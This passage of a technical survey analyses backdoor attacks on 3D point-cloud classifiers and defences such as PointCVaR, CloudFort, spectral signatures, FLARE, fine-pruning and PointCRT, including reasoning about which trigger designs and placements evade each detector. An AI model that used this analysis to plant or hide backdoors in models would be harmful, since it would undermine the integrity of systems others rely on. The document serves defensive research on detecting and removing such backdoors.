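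The idea follows from the theory of critical points (the points whose features survive pooling), but it is unclear whether anyone has tested it as a backdoor detector. The closest evidence comes from plots by Xiang and colleagues, in which at least some of the inserted points were critical in all 36 triggered clouds. The plots show that a trigger controls some channels, but not that it controls more of them than an ordinary part of an object, such as a wing tip, does.

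The four-point example from the first section suggests that a trigger point may not need to control more channels than other points. After adding a fifth point flips the label from "chair" to "toilet", p₁, p₂ and the fifth point each control one channel, so counting channels does not identify the trigger. Deleting these three points one at a time does, because the label returns to "chair" only when the fifth point is deleted.

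A defender can therefore learn more by removing the group and computing γ(max h(x)) over the remaining points. This takes little computation in a simple PointNet, because the remaining points keep their features and only the pooling and the final network γ have to run again. In PointNet++ and DGCNN, the whole network has to run again, since deleting a point changes its neighbours' features. In any architecture, the defender must first guess which points form a group, which is harder when a cluster touches the object because no gap separates them.

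### Saliency maps and Grad-CAM

A saliency map avoids the guess by using gradients to estimate how much each point contributes. Deletion has no gradient, because a point is either present or absent. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, replaced deletion with a gradual movement towards the centre of the cloud, where a point has little influence on the shape. In its simplest form, the score is

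sᵢ = −rᵢ · ∂L/∂rᵢ,

where rᵢ is the point's distance from the centre and L is the loss for the label under examination. A high score means that moving the point to the centre would raise the loss, so the point supports that label.

Feng and colleagues used this type of map to compare their spectral trigger, SPBA, with the inserted sphere of PointBA-I. They coloured the 40 highest-scoring points red. The sphere stood out clearly, while the red points on the SPBA shape were distributed similarly to those from a clean model. They presented only pictures as evidence and reported no count of how many red points belonged to either trigger.

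Trigger size explains much of the difference. The sphere has about 31 points, so 40 red points can cover all of it. SPBA moves an average of 452 of the 1,024 points, so 40 points chosen at random would include about 18 moved points. Even a map that marked only moved points could look ordinary, because those points are part of the object's surface.

The score may also understate a trigger near the centre. Some experiments place the sphere at a tenth of the distance from the origin that Feng and colleagues use. With the same gradient, the factor rᵢ would make the inner sphere's scores ten times lower. This follows from the formula and would be easy to test by comparing the two positions.

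Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues developed for images in 2017, uses the features as well as the gradients. For points, it can take this form:

heatᵢ = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aᵢₖ), where wₖ is the average of ∂y/∂Aᵢₖ over all points i.

Here Aᵢₖ is the value of channel k at point i, and y is the score of the predicted class. A point gets a high value if its features are large in the channels that raise that score.

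The saliency map and Grad-CAM can highlight different points in a cluster. Suppose the attacker adds a sixth point to the example, with a value of 1.4 in the third channel, just below the fifth point's 1.5. The sixth point doesn't set the maximum in any channel, so its gradient is zero and the saliency map leaves it out. But its Grad-CAM value is 0.47, almost as high as the fifth point's 0.50. In a simple PointNet, Grad-CAM should therefore highlight a whole ball of points where a gradient map highlights only the few that set the maxima.

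*Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* tested a version of Grad-CAM that Bian and colleagues had extended to point clouds. The method located an inserted sphere but not SRBA, the trigger that shifts normals or reflected intensity. SRBA alters points scattered over the entire object, and the method highlighted scattered points, as it did on clean inputs. This comparison also consists of pictures.

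Every input has 40 most salient points, with or without a trigger, so neither map alone shows whether a trigger is present. To detect one, a defender would have to measure how tightly the highlighted points cluster and compare the result with a threshold set on clean shapes.

### Deleting the riskiest points

A defence can also delete the influential points and classify what remains. *PointCVaR* (Li, Lu and colleagues, AAAI 2024) describes such a method. Two of its researchers had earlier helped design the PointBA triggers.

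PointCVaR begins by giving every point a risk. It computes a score S for the whole cloud and measures how strongly S responds to a small change in the features of point i at layer l of the network:

ρᵢˡ = ‖∂S/∂xᵢˡ‖.

It then divides by the combined size of the gradients in that layer and averages over the layers:

rᵢ = average over l of ρᵢˡ / √(Σⱼ (ρⱼˡ)²).

The division makes layers comparable. If 1,024 points had equal influence in a layer, each would get a value of 1/32, and if one point had all the influence, it would get 1.

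The score S is the cross-entropy loss of the model's prediction plus a measure of uneven spacing. PointCVaR measures uneven spacing as the standard deviation, across all points, of each point's average distance to its nearest neighbours. This term assigns stray points a higher risk even if they hardly affect the label.

Most points have a low risk, but a few have a very high one. Li and colleagues use two measures from finance to describe this high-risk tail. The value at risk, VaR_α, is the smallest threshold for which at least a fraction α of the points have a risk at or below it. The conditional value at risk, CVaR_α, is the average risk of the points at or above that threshold. With 1,024 points and α = 0.99, CVaR_α is roughly the average risk of the ten or eleven riskiest points.

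The defence chooses which points to keep so that this tail average becomes as small as possible:

minimise CVaR_α(w₁r₁, …, w_N r_N),

subject to: each wᵢ is 0 or 1, and Σ wᵢ ≥ δN.

A weight of 0 deletes a point, and δ is the share the defender insists on keeping. Allowing weights between 0 and 1, and adding a variable ζ that takes the place of VaR, turns this into a linear program, a standard problem with efficient solvers:

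minimise ζ + Σ max(wᵢrᵢ − ζ, 0) / ((1 − α)N).

In practice, Li and colleagues use a shortcut that ranks the points by risk and deletes the top few per cent, without using the level α. The financial theory gives a reason for deleting the riskiest points, but the algorithm would be the same without it.

Both versions assume that the risks stay roughly constant as points are deleted. The multi-step version makes this more plausible by deleting only a few points at a time and recalculating all the risks after each of 20 rounds. For a cloud of 1,024 points, the published settings delete 82 points at once in the single-step version and 60 points, three per round, in the multi-step version.

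The next table gives accuracy in per cent on shapes carrying the sphere, for backdoors planted with false labels. PCT and GDANet are two later architectures.

| Network | Dataset | No deletion | One step | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | ModelNet40 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 85.7 |
| DGCNN | ModelNet40 | 4.1 | 83.7 | 88.6 |
| PCT | ModelNet40 | 4.1 | 83.6 | 87.7 |
| GDANet | ModelNet40 | 4.1 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
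| PointNet | ShapeNet | 10.0 | 10.0 | 88.9 |
| DGCNN | ShapeNet | 10.0 | 99.0 | 97.9 |
| PCT | ShapeNet | 10.0 | 93.5 | 96.1 |
| GDANet | ShapeNet | 10.0 | 97.9 | 98.8 |

A network would also score 4.1 per cent if it gave every test shape the label of a class containing 100 of the 2,468 shapes, so the trigger presumably worked nearly every time.

On PointNet, deleting 82 points at once had almost no effect, while deleting 60 in small rounds restored most labels. With five rounds instead of 20, accuracy reached only 35.8 per cent. Max pooling probably explains this. The points of a sphere have similar features, and only a few of them set the maxima at a time. The others get little or no gradient from the classification loss, so they look harmless. Once the first few are deleted, their neighbours supply nearly the same maxima, and the gradients must be recalculated to find them. In DGCNN, a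 point's features depend on its neighbours, so gradients reach more of the sphere, which would explain why one step was usually enough there.

*CloudFort* describes PointCVaR as having limited effect on backdoor triggers, which is true of the single-step version on PointNet but contradicts the multi-step results. Li and colleagues claim that the multi-step version achieves more than 80 per cent accuracy across all models and datasets, which is a slight overstatement. For clean-label backdoors in PointNet, it reached 78.3 per cent on ModelNet40 and 75.4 per cent on ShapeNet, up from 39.2 and 34.7 per cent.

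The defence also deletes points from clean shapes, because it has no step that decides whether an input is suspicious. With 20 steps, PointNet correctly classified about 85 per cent of clean ModelNet40 shapes and almost the same share of triggered ones, so most of the remaining errors probably come from losing useful points rather than from surviving triggers. Computing gradients 20 times also takes about 20 times as long as computing them once, and the defender needs access to the model's internals.

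Li and colleagues found that the tail average was significantly higher for shapes with added points than for the same shapes without them (p < 0.01), so it might help flag inputs that contain triggers. But they compared each noisy shape with its own clean version, which a defender does not have. A chair with a trigger could have a higher tail average than the same chair without one and still be well within the normal range for chairs.

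### Leaving out one region at a time

CloudFort needs neither gradients nor clean data. It removes different parts of the cloud and compares the model's labels for what remains.

1. Cut the space around the object into eight regions with three perpendicular planes, and make eight copies of the cloud, each missing one region.
2. Turn the planes by 45° about the x-axis and make eight more copies. Do the same for the y-axis and the z-axis, always starting from the original planes.
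3. Classify all 32 copies.
4. Count g, the number of groups (out of four) whose eight labels are not all the same, and u, the number of different labels among all 32.
5. Report a trigger if g = 3 and u is at most 3, or if g = 4 and u is at most 4.
6. If there is no trigger, keep the model's original label. If there is one, return the label whose number of votes is closest to four.

Suppose a chair carries a small cluster that makes the model label it as a toilet. In each group of eight copies, the model labels the seven that keep the cluster "toilet" and the one that loses it "chair". This gives g = 4, u = 2, 28 votes for "toilet" and four for "chair", so CloudFort returns "chair". Copies of a clean object may also get different labels when they lose essential parts, but those labels tend to scatter over more classes, which is why u has an upper limit.

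*CloudFort* tested different class pairs and networks but only one type of trigger, a PCBA cluster of 32 points on a small sphere. Each cell of the next table gives the attack success rate with the defence in place, followed by the share of triggered shapes that got their true label back, both in per cent.

| Source → target | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop → chair | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 5 / 95 |
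| Cone → lamp | 5 / 80 | 5 / 85 | 1 / 80 |
| Chair → toilet | 14 / 79 | 1 / 93 | 5 / 75 |
| Keyboard → stairs | 0 / 95 | 0 / 100 | 5 / 95 |
| Bed → glass box | 9 / 82 | 4 / 93 | 9 / 84 |
| Bottle → car | 0 / 95 | 0 / 97 | 3 / 95 |
| Car → plant | 94 / 2 | 76 / 24 | 63 / 12 |
| Person → car | 10 / 75 | 5 / 85 | 0 / 80 |

A low attack success rate does not mean that the defence restored the right label, because often some of the triggered inputs get a different wrong label. In DGCNN, 5 per cent of the triggered chairs were still labelled "toilet" and 75 per cent were labelled "chair", so the remaining 20 per cent got some other label.

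With CloudFort, accuracy on clean shapes was between 78.9 and 84.8 per cent. Feng and colleagues' clean networks, which used the same three architectures, reached 89 to 91 per cent. If CloudFort's networks would have done as well without the defence, the defence lowered their accuracy by about 6 to 11 points, and at least that share of clean shapes must have set off a false alarm, because CloudFort changes a label only after it reports a trigger. *CloudFort* does not list false alarms separately.

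A simpler version with only the unrotated planes reduced the success rate to between 0 and 15 per cent on the seven pairs other than car and plant, but its accuracy on clean shapes was lower, at 72.1 to 82.4 per cent. The three rotated groups therefore seem to help mainly by preventing false alarms.

*CloudFort* attributes its failure on cars and plants to similarity between the classes. In a two-dimensional plot of PointNet's features, one car lay among the plants, whereas no cars overlapped with flower pots or bathtubs. With the defence in place, attacks from cars to those two classes succeeded only 6 and 18 per cent of the time. One car in a two-dimensional plot is weak evidence for this explanation, given that the defence failed on 94 per cent of triggered cars.

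Another possible explanation is that a cutting plane passes through the trigger cluster. CloudFort relies on one region containing the entire trigger. If the plane splits the cluster, removing either region leaves about half of the 32 points. That may be enough to activate the backdoor, since Xiang and colleagues found that five inserted points could work. All eight labels in that group would then agree.

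Assuming that the planes meet at the centre of the cloud, a cluster directly above, below or beside the centre lies on at least one plane in all four groups, because turning the planes about one axis leaves one of them unchanged. CloudFort would detect no disagreement and keep the attacker's label. PCBA optimises a separate position for each class pair, so the trigger for cars and plants could be in one of these positions while those for the other car pairs are not. Moving that trigger a short distance sideways and repeating the test would show whether position or similarity caused the failure.

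The same geometry creates a problem with the standard ball at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The ball lies well inside one region of the unrotated group, but the rotated planes y = z, x = z and x = y all pass through its centre. Only one group would then show the expected split, and the rule requires at least three. Randomly shifting the planes or using overlapping regions might fix this, but would require more predictions.

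### Triggers spread over the whole shape

Removing a region works against a compact trigger because one copy loses the whole trigger but only part of the object. A rotation affects the whole object, so it survives the removal. If the attacker turns a chair by 10° and the defender removes any eighth of the space, the rest of the chair is still turned by 10°. If the backdoor also works on incomplete shapes, all 32 copies get the attacker's label, so CloudFort finds g = 0 and reports no trigger. The same applies to NRBdoor's shear and, approximately, to IRBA's bending and UAtt3D's even spacing, because every remaining part is still altered.

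SPBA lies between these cases. If its 452 moved points were spread evenly, removing one region would delete about 57 and leave 395. Feng and colleagues trained PointNet++ with a version that altered a single patch of 32 points, and the attack still succeeded 97.4 per cent of the time. Removing the right region might defeat that version because it is compact. The standard version alters 16 patches, and if the network has learned to respond to any one of them, the defender would have to remove all 16 at once.

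Deleting risky points should fail for a similar reason. PointCVaR's 60 deletions could remove at most 13 per cent of the points that SPBA moves, and deleting points from a rotated chair does not undo the rotation. These are predictions based on how the attacks work, because the only backdoor triggers Li and colleagues tested were inserted spheres.

Random sampling becomes much less effective as a trigger covers more points. PointGuard, an earlier defence that *CloudFort* describes, classifies many random subsets of the points and takes a majority vote. If each subset has 16 of 1,024 points, it misses a 32-point trigger completely about 60 per cent of the time, so most votes come from clean points. It misses all 452 points of SPBA less than once in 10,000 draws, and if the trigger is a rotation of the whole shape, every subset is affected. *CloudFort* reports that PointGuard often loses too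 much accuracy on normal inputs, possibly because small subsets contain little of the object.

### From a restored label to a located trigger

Both defences produce information about the trigger's position that their decision rules do not use. When CloudFort finds one copy in a group whose label differs from the others, the region missing from that copy probably contains the trigger. Each of the four groups gives a different region, and the trigger should lie where they overlap. With PointCVaR, a defender could compare the labels before and after deletion. If the label changes and many of the deleted points lie close together, those points are likely to be the trigger.

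If deleting a few points changes the predicted label, that doesn't prove they form a trigger. The deletion can also correct an ordinary mistake, for example when a stray reflection makes a night stand look like a table. A defender with some clean shapes could insert the suspected points at the same position in shapes from several other classes. A planted trigger should give many of them the same wrong label, while a stray reflection should affect only shapes already close to a decision boundary. This test would be less conclusive for a PCBA trigger, which may work on only one source class.

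To measure how well a method locates triggers, researchers would need to report what share of the suspected points belong to the trigger and what share of the trigger's points are among those suspected. Accuracy after deleting the suspected points measures neither, because removing half of a spherical trigger along with 40 useful points might restore the correct label just as well as removing exactly the sphere.

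According to Feng and colleagues, the method in *Cross-Modal Driven Object Restoration for 3D Point Cloud Backdoor Defense* (Lian, Du and colleagues, 2025) removes triggers by reconstructing the point cloud with cues from another modality (a different kind of data about the same object). Reconstruction could in principle help against triggers that have no separate points to delete, because it can change every point. Comparing the original and restored clouds could also show where they differ, but the differences would include ordinary reconstruction errors. If the other modality is a camera image, the image would not show a digitally inserted cluster, but it would show a ball that a pedestrian actually carries, and a faithful reconstruction might include that ball.

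## Do a network's internal activations give a backdoor away?

A defender who has the training data can look for poisoned shapes before anyone uses the model by comparing the activations that different shapes produce inside the network. Suppose an attacker has added a trigger to some chairs and relabelled them as toilets. The trained network classifies both these chairs and real toilets as toilets, but it uses different features to do so, and this difference may be visible in its activations.

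### Two clusters under one label

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, built a detector on this idea.

1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Record every training sample's activations in the last hidden layer, and group the samples by predicted class.
3. Reduce each group's activations to a few dimensions with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions in the data.
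4. Split each group in two with k-means, which assigns every sample to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the assignments settle.

K-means always returns two clusters, even in a clean class, so the defender needs another test to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The simplest test is to compare their sizes. Clean classes tended to split about evenly, while a class with 10 per cent poison produced one cluster containing roughly 10 per cent of the samples.

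Another test is the silhouette score. A sample's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to its own cluster and b is its average distance to the other cluster. An average score near 0 means that the clusters overlap. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as poisoned if its average score is above a threshold of 0.10 to 0.15.

The defender can also train a new model without one of the clusters, then use it to classify the samples in that cluster. If the model assigns more of them to some other class than to their given label, they are probably poisoned, and that other class is probably the source.

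In tests on handwritten digits, road signs and film reviews, k-means put the poisoned samples in a different cluster from the clean ones more than 99 per cent of the time. The method does worse on weaknesses that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that image sets that included images with triggers found in unattacked models had silhouette scores overlapping with those of entirely clean sets.

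The size and silhouette tests treat the smaller cluster as the poisoned one, so they work only if the attacker has poisoned less than half of the class. Many point-cloud experiments don't meet this condition. Feng and colleagues relabel 10 per cent of ModelNet40's 9,843 training shapes as chairs. The 984 poisoned shapes then outnumber the 889 real chairs, so the smaller cluster would be the clean one. The retraining test does not need the poison to be a minority. But it counts only the most common other class, and that count would be low if the poison came from dozens of source classes, because the predictions would be divided among them.

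### The direction of greatest spread

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each sample a score instead of assigning it to a cluster. For the n training samples with a given label, let R(xᵢ) be the feature vector of sample i in a late layer and R̄ the average of these vectors. The centred feature matrix M has one row for each sample, R(xᵢ) − R̄. Its top right singular vector v is the unit vector that maximises ‖Mv‖, which makes it the direction in which the features vary most. The outlier score is

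τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².

The defender sets an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples, removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring samples from each class, and trains a new network on the rest.

The square matters because v and −v are equally valid answers. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for models that several parties train without sharing their data, uses the projection without the square and flags high values. This works only if the defender also makes sure v points towards the poisoned samples.

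The score is useful if the trigger causes more variation than ordinary differences within the class. Let q be the poisoned share of the class and Δ the distance between the average features of poisoned and clean samples. Poisoning adds q(1 − q)Δ² to the variance along the line joining the two averages. Suppose clean toilets have a variance of 1 along this line and 4 along another line that reflects their size. The first line becomes the direction of greatest spread only when q(1 − q)Δ² exceeds 3. This requires Δ to exceed 4 if a quarter of the class is poisoned, and 8.8 if only 4 per cent is.

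Tran and colleagues prove a general version for q below one half. If each group's variance is at most σ² in every direction and Δ² ≥ 6σ²/q, a threshold on the score can separate nearly all poisoned samples from nearly all clean ones.

In tests on CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images in a class of 5,000 were enough to create a working backdoor. Filtering removed many of the poisoned images, often all of them, and after retraining the attack worked at most 1 percentage point more often than on a clean network. In one class, adding poison raised the largest singular value from 1,017 to 1,884. The method failed on raw pixels, which suggests that training amplifies the trigger's signal.

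An attacker can avoid this signal by making the poisoned features resemble clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, in which the filter flagged 135. For most class pairs it caught none of the poisoned images, whereas flagging 135 images at random would have caught about 17.

### Tests on point clouds

Xiang and colleagues applied activation clustering to one of their own attacks on PointNet, which uses trigger points spaced evenly on a small sphere. They plotted the last hidden layer's features in two dimensions and could not separate the poisoned shapes from the clean shapes of the target class. They argue that defences of this kind depend heavily on the network's architecture.

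The evidence is a single plot, and groups that overlap in two dimensions may still be separable in the full feature space. But PointNet's design could plausibly explain the overlap. In the four-point example, the chair with the added fifth point has pooled values of (0.9, 0.8, 1.5), while a real toilet might have (0.2, 0.3, 1.5). These are still clearly different, but the later layers only have to give both shapes the same label. Both get a toilet score of 3.0, and a layer that kept little besides that score would have similar activations for both.

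A defender could therefore cluster the pooled values instead of the last hidden layer's activations. This might work for rotation triggers too, since a chair turned by 10° probably still has more in common with other chairs than with toilets. The method would then detect mislabeled samples, whatever the trigger. It is unclear whether anyone has tried it.

In a clean-label attack, such a method has no wrong labels to find. Li and colleagues say that their version can bypass data filtering. But it rotates each poisoned shape to move its features, as measured in a clean network, as far as possible from those of the rest of the class. If those differences remained after training on the poisoned data, they could make the shapes easier to find.

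*Good Can Sometimes be Bad* reports the most recent test of spectral signatures on point clouds. Its attack, UAtt3D, spaces the points of a shape evenly. After the researchers filtered the training set and trained on the remainder, the attack still succeeded 87.19 per cent of the time. In a separate test on DGCNN without a defence, it succeeded 92.06 per cent of the time. The supplement does not state which network they used for the filtering test, how many shapes the filter removed, or how the filter performed against other triggers.

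The proportions in the experiment make the result hard to interpret. The attacker poisons 5 per cent of the training set, or 492 shapes, and targets the dataset's second class. In alphabetical order that is "bathtub", which has only 106 training shapes, so poisoned shapes would outnumber real bathtubs by more than four to one and the class average would be closer to the poisoned shapes. If the trigger did determine the top direction, the average bathtub would lie 4.6 times as far from the class average as the average poisoned shape, and the filter would delete bathtubs first.

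The standard removal rule would not work either, because deleting 1.5 × 492 = 738 shapes from each class would empty every class except chairs. The researchers presumably removed fewer. The attack may have survived because of these proportions, not because even spacing leaves no trace in the features. A test with poison at 10 or 20 per cent of the target class would be more informative.

### FLARE

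Activation clustering and spectral signatures usually examine one layer and one class at a time. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) found in *FLARE* that poisoned images stand out in different layers depending on the attack. Activation clustering can also fail when a trigger has many target classes. On CIFAR-10, it caught 99.5 per cent of poisoned images when a patch trigger had a single target, but only 0.04 per cent when the same kind of trigger shifted each class to the next one in the list.

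FLARE combines activations from many layers and searches the whole training set at once.

1. Train a network on the suspicious data. For each channel, take the mean μ and variance σ² that the network stores for batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's outputs.
2. Convert each activation a in that channel to exp(−(a − μ)²/2σ²)/√(2πσ²), which is small when a is unusually high or low. (The published formula lacks the square, but without it only high activations would give small values.)
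3. Keep the smallest value in each channel, and join these values from all layers into one list per sample.
4. Compress the lists with UMAP, which reduces the number of dimensions while keeping similar samples close together.
5. Build a tree of clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that gradually raises the density it requires and records when each cluster breaks up. Split the tree at the top into two clusters.
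6. If the larger cluster and its largest branches all break up too soon, leave out the last remaining layer and repeat from step 4. Late layers separate the clean classes from one another, which can hide the split between clean and poisoned samples.
7. Label the more stable of the two clusters as poisoned.

A cluster's stability is the density at which it breaks up minus the density at which it first appears, where density is the inverse of the distance between neighbours. Suppose a clean cluster and a poisoned cluster both appear at a density of 0.5. If the clean cluster breaks up at a density of 1 (a distance of 1) and the poisoned cluster at 5 (a distance of 0.2), their stabilities are 0.5 and 4.5. Hou and colleagues expect the poisoned cluster to be more stable because poisoned samples share the trigger's features, while clean samples come from many classes.

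On CIFAR-10, FLARE caught at least 95 per cent of the poisoned images in 21 of 22 attacks and 80.5 per cent in the other. It never wrongly flagged more than 0.3 per cent of the clean images. All of Hou and colleagues' experiments used images.

Feng and colleagues then applied it to poisoned ModelNet40 data with DGCNN, reasoning that the method does not depend on the type of input. The last column below follows from their 10 per cent poisoning rate.

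| Trigger | Poisoned shapes caught (%) | Poisoned shapes missed, of 984 |
|---|---|---|
| PointBA-I (inserted sphere) | 56.93 | 424 |
| PointBA-O (10° rotation) | 62.01 | 374 |
| IRBA (local bending) | 47.97 | 512 |
| IBAPC (spectral, whole cloud) | 38.01 | 610 |
| SPBA (spectral, patches) | 29.78 | 691 |

Removing the flagged shapes would probably not prevent the SPBA backdoor. The 691 missed shapes make up at least 7 per cent of the remaining data, above the 2.5 per cent that was enough for SPBA to work on PointNet++. Feng and colleagues do not report retraining a network on the filtered data, which would show whether filtering prevents the backdoor for each of the five triggers.

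It is impossible to tell from these figures whether FLARE works on point clouds, because the false-positive rates are missing. Flagging half the dataset at random would catch about 50 per cent of the poisoned shapes, more than FLARE caught for three of the five triggers. A true-positive rate of 57 per cent would be useful if FLARE wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of clean shapes, but no better than random flagging if it wrongly flagged 57 per cent. Even with a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, FLARE would discard 886 clean shapes to remove 560 that carry the sphere trigger. FLARE may also have sometimes picked the wrong cluster, which could explain the lowest true-positive rates.

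In the image experiments, raising the stability threshold in step 6 from 0.03 to 0.04 increased the false-positive rate for one clean-label attack from 0 to 33.9 per cent, while the true-positive rate stayed at 100 per cent. Anyone repeating the point-cloud test would therefore need to know the threshold and which layers FLARE kept.

One possible reason for the weaker results is that DGCNN keeps all 1,024 points in every layer, so step 3 always picks the most extreme of at least 1,024 activations. If these were independent and normally distributed, the most extreme would typically lie about 3.3 standard deviations from the mean even in a clean shape, compared with about 1.9 in a late layer of an image network with a 4 × 4 grid of positions. A trigger therefore has to cause a larger deviation in DGCNN before FLARE can detect it. This would not explain why FLARE caught more rotated shapes than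 shapes with an inserted sphere.

### Pruning rarely used units

A defender without the training data can look for the backdoor in the network's units. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) targets units that respond to the trigger but hardly at all to clean inputs. The defender measures the average activation of each unit in a late layer on clean inputs, then removes the units one by one, starting with the least active. Removing the first few changes little, because neither clean inputs nor inputs with the trigger activate them much. The next ones carry the backdoor, so removing them lowers the attack success rate. The defender stops when accuracy on clean inputs starts to fall, and can then fine-tune the network briefly on clean data.

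Pruning alone reduced the attack success rate from 99 to 0 per cent for face recognition, from 77 to 13 per cent for speech and from 98 to 35 per cent for traffic signs. An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into the units that clean inputs use.

Later attacks often survive without that precaution. In Hou and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, fine-pruning reduced the success rate of a patch trigger from 100 to 0.8 per cent, but an attack with a different trigger for each image succeeded 79 per cent of the time. Both networks lost about ten percentage points of accuracy on clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, all four single-target attacks still succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. *Detector Collapse* (2024) reports that neither pruning nor fine-tuning on clean images repaired a backdoored image object detector, and suggests that the detector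 used the same units for clean inputs and the backdoor.

The natural units to prune in PointNet are the 1,024 channels that feed the max-pooling step. A defender should rank these channels by their pooled values, because the later layers receive only each channel's maximum over the points. Suppose a channel averages 0.3 over the 1,024 points of a clean shape, with a maximum of 0.7, and 32 of those points then become trigger points with a value of 1.5. The average rises only to 0.34, but the maximum rises to 1.5.

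Few channels are likely to look unused by this measure. If each point had an independent 1 per cent chance of activating a channel, at least one of 1,024 points would do so in 99.997 per cent of shapes. Neighbouring points are not independent, but a channel's pooled value is still zero only if the channel is inactive over the whole surface.

Whether pruning works depends on which channels the backdoor uses. If the backdoor has its own channel that stays near zero for clean shapes, the defender can remove that channel with almost no effect on how the network classifies those shapes. In the four-point example, however, the added point acts through the third channel, which the network also needs to recognise real toilets. Removing that channel disables the backdoor but gives every toilet a toilet score of zero. PCBA backdoors seem likely to share channels in this way, because the attacker picks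 a trigger position that already favours the target class.

A rotation trigger may leave no unused channel to prune, because it changes pooled values throughout the network. If the backdoor responds to a low value in some channel, pruning could even activate it on clean shapes, because setting that channel to zero gives every clean shape the low value too. Replacing the channel's values with their average over clean shapes would avoid this.

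These are predictions, and it is unclear whether anyone has tested pruning or fine-tuning on a backdoored point-cloud classifier. Xiang and colleagues argued only that how well pruning works depends on how compact the network is, since a small network has few spare units for a backdoor to occupy. The closest experiment changed how the model was trained instead of repairing a trained one. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* reports that adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered to fool it, lowered UAtt3D's success rate by 9.54 per cent.

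### Following one input through the layers

TED++ (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a detector that checks single inputs at run time, has been tested only on images. The tests used ResNet-18 networks and the CIFAR-10, GTSRB (traffic sign) and Tiny ImageNet datasets.

At each layer, TED++ sorts a small set of clean images by how close their activations are to the input's, and records the rank of the first image whose true label matches the model's prediction for the input. A clean photo of a dog should have another dog near the top of the list in every layer. A triggered photo of a truck that the model labels "dog" may be far from any dog in the middle layers.

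The nearest clean image of a class can still be far from the input, so TED++ also estimates how far apart clean images of a class normally are. An input farther than that from its nearest match gets the worst possible rank. TED++ then uses principal component analysis to compare the input's ranks across all layers with the patterns typical of clean images, and flags the input if its ranks fit poorly. With five clean images per class, its average AUC was 0.967 on CIFAR-10 and 0.958 on GTSRB, each over nine attacks, and 0.892 on Tiny ImageNet over four.

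TED++ would need a different distance measure for point clouds. It compares activations entry by entry, which makes sense for images because each entry corresponds to a fixed position in the grid. In point clouds, entry 17 might describe a chair's leg in one cloud and its back in another. Taking each channel's maximum over the points would make the activations comparable at every layer. But in a PointNet, a small inserted cluster that set only a few of those maxima might barely change the distances.

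## Which triggers get past run-time detection, and at what cost to the attacker?

Researchers tested most of the detectors described so far on different triggers and networks, which makes their results hard to compare. Feng and colleagues ran one detector, PointCRT, on five triggers, poisoning 10 per cent of the training shapes in every case. PointCRT records how severe each type of corruption must be to change an input's label.

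| Trigger | F1 (%) | AUC (%) | Rough share caught at 5% false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointBA-I (inserted sphere) | 95.94 | 97.52 | 87 |
| IRBA (local bending) | 93.98 | 95.75 | 79 |
| IBAPC (spectral, whole cloud) | 92.84 | 92.93 | 67 |
| SPBA (spectral, patches) | 87.76 | 87.89 | 50 |
| PointBA-O (10° rotation) | 72.89 | 77.76 | 29 |

The values for IRBA and SPBA come from Wizwand's *Backdoor Attack Detection on 3D Point Cloud*, an online list of benchmark results whose values for the other three triggers match the paper's. The last column is calculated from the AUC, assuming that the detector's scores for clean and triggered inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread. On that assumption, with SPBA's AUC of 88 per cent, a defender who accepts one false alarm per 20 clean objects would miss half of the SPBA inputs.

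The F1 score for the rotation is even weaker than it looks, because a detector that flags every input gets 66.7 per cent, only 6 points lower, on a test set with equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs.

PointCRT detects some geometric triggers much better than others. Although IRBA adds no points, PointCRT detects it almost as well as the inserted sphere. The AUC for the rotation trigger is 18 points lower.

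The size of the change does not explain how hard each trigger is to detect. Feng and colleagues measured average Chamfer distances (in thousandths) of 18.54 for IRBA, 5.31 for the rotation, 4.08 for the sphere, 1.52 for IBAPC and 1.08 for SPBA. The rotation changes the cloud more than the sphere does but is much harder to detect.

The order changes again when people judge how suspicious the triggers look. Twenty participants saw a clean shape next to five altered versions and rated from 1 to 5 how likely each was to have been modified. The sphere scored 4.79, IRBA 4.05, the rotation 3.33, IBAPC 2.76 and SPBA 1.53. *Invisible Backdoor Attack Against 3D Point Cloud Classifier in Graph Spectral Domain*, which introduced IBAPC, presents the trigger as a way to avoid alarming human inspectors, but being harder for people to notice gave it little protection against PointCRT.

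### Why a rotation might be harder to detect

Failed attacks can explain only a small part of PointCRT's low AUC against rotation. A rotated shape that keeps its true label gives the detector little to find, but such failures were rare. Feng and colleagues describe the rotation's attack performance as limited, yet in their own tests it succeeded 95.69 per cent of the time on average, slightly more often than IRBA or IBAPC. If PointCRT could only guess on the remaining 4 per cent and separated all the others perfectly, its AUC would still be about 98 per cent.

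The explanations that follow are hypotheses, and the paper does not test them.

Rotating a chair leaves every distance between its points unchanged, so the density and smoothness of its surface stay the same. Noise, missing patches and deformations may therefore affect a rotated chair much as they affect an ordinary one, which would leave PointCRT's classifier with few differences to learn. IRBA changes those distances, so its chairs are already distorted before the defender corrupts them, and their predicted labels may change at unusual levels of corruption.

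Further rotation is the corruption most likely to expose the trigger, but it may affect clean and triggered shapes equally. Suppose the backdoored model gives the attacker's label to any chair turned by more than 5° in the trigger's direction. A random turn then changes the label of a clean chair at 0° if it exceeds 5° in that direction, and the label of a triggered chair at 10° if it exceeds 5° in the opposite direction. These turns are equally likely, so the two chairs get similar scores. An inserted sphere lacks this advantage because turning a clean chair does not add a sphere. If this explanation is right, a rotation backdoor also undermines PointCRT's premise that clean shapes react similarly to corruption in every backdoored model.

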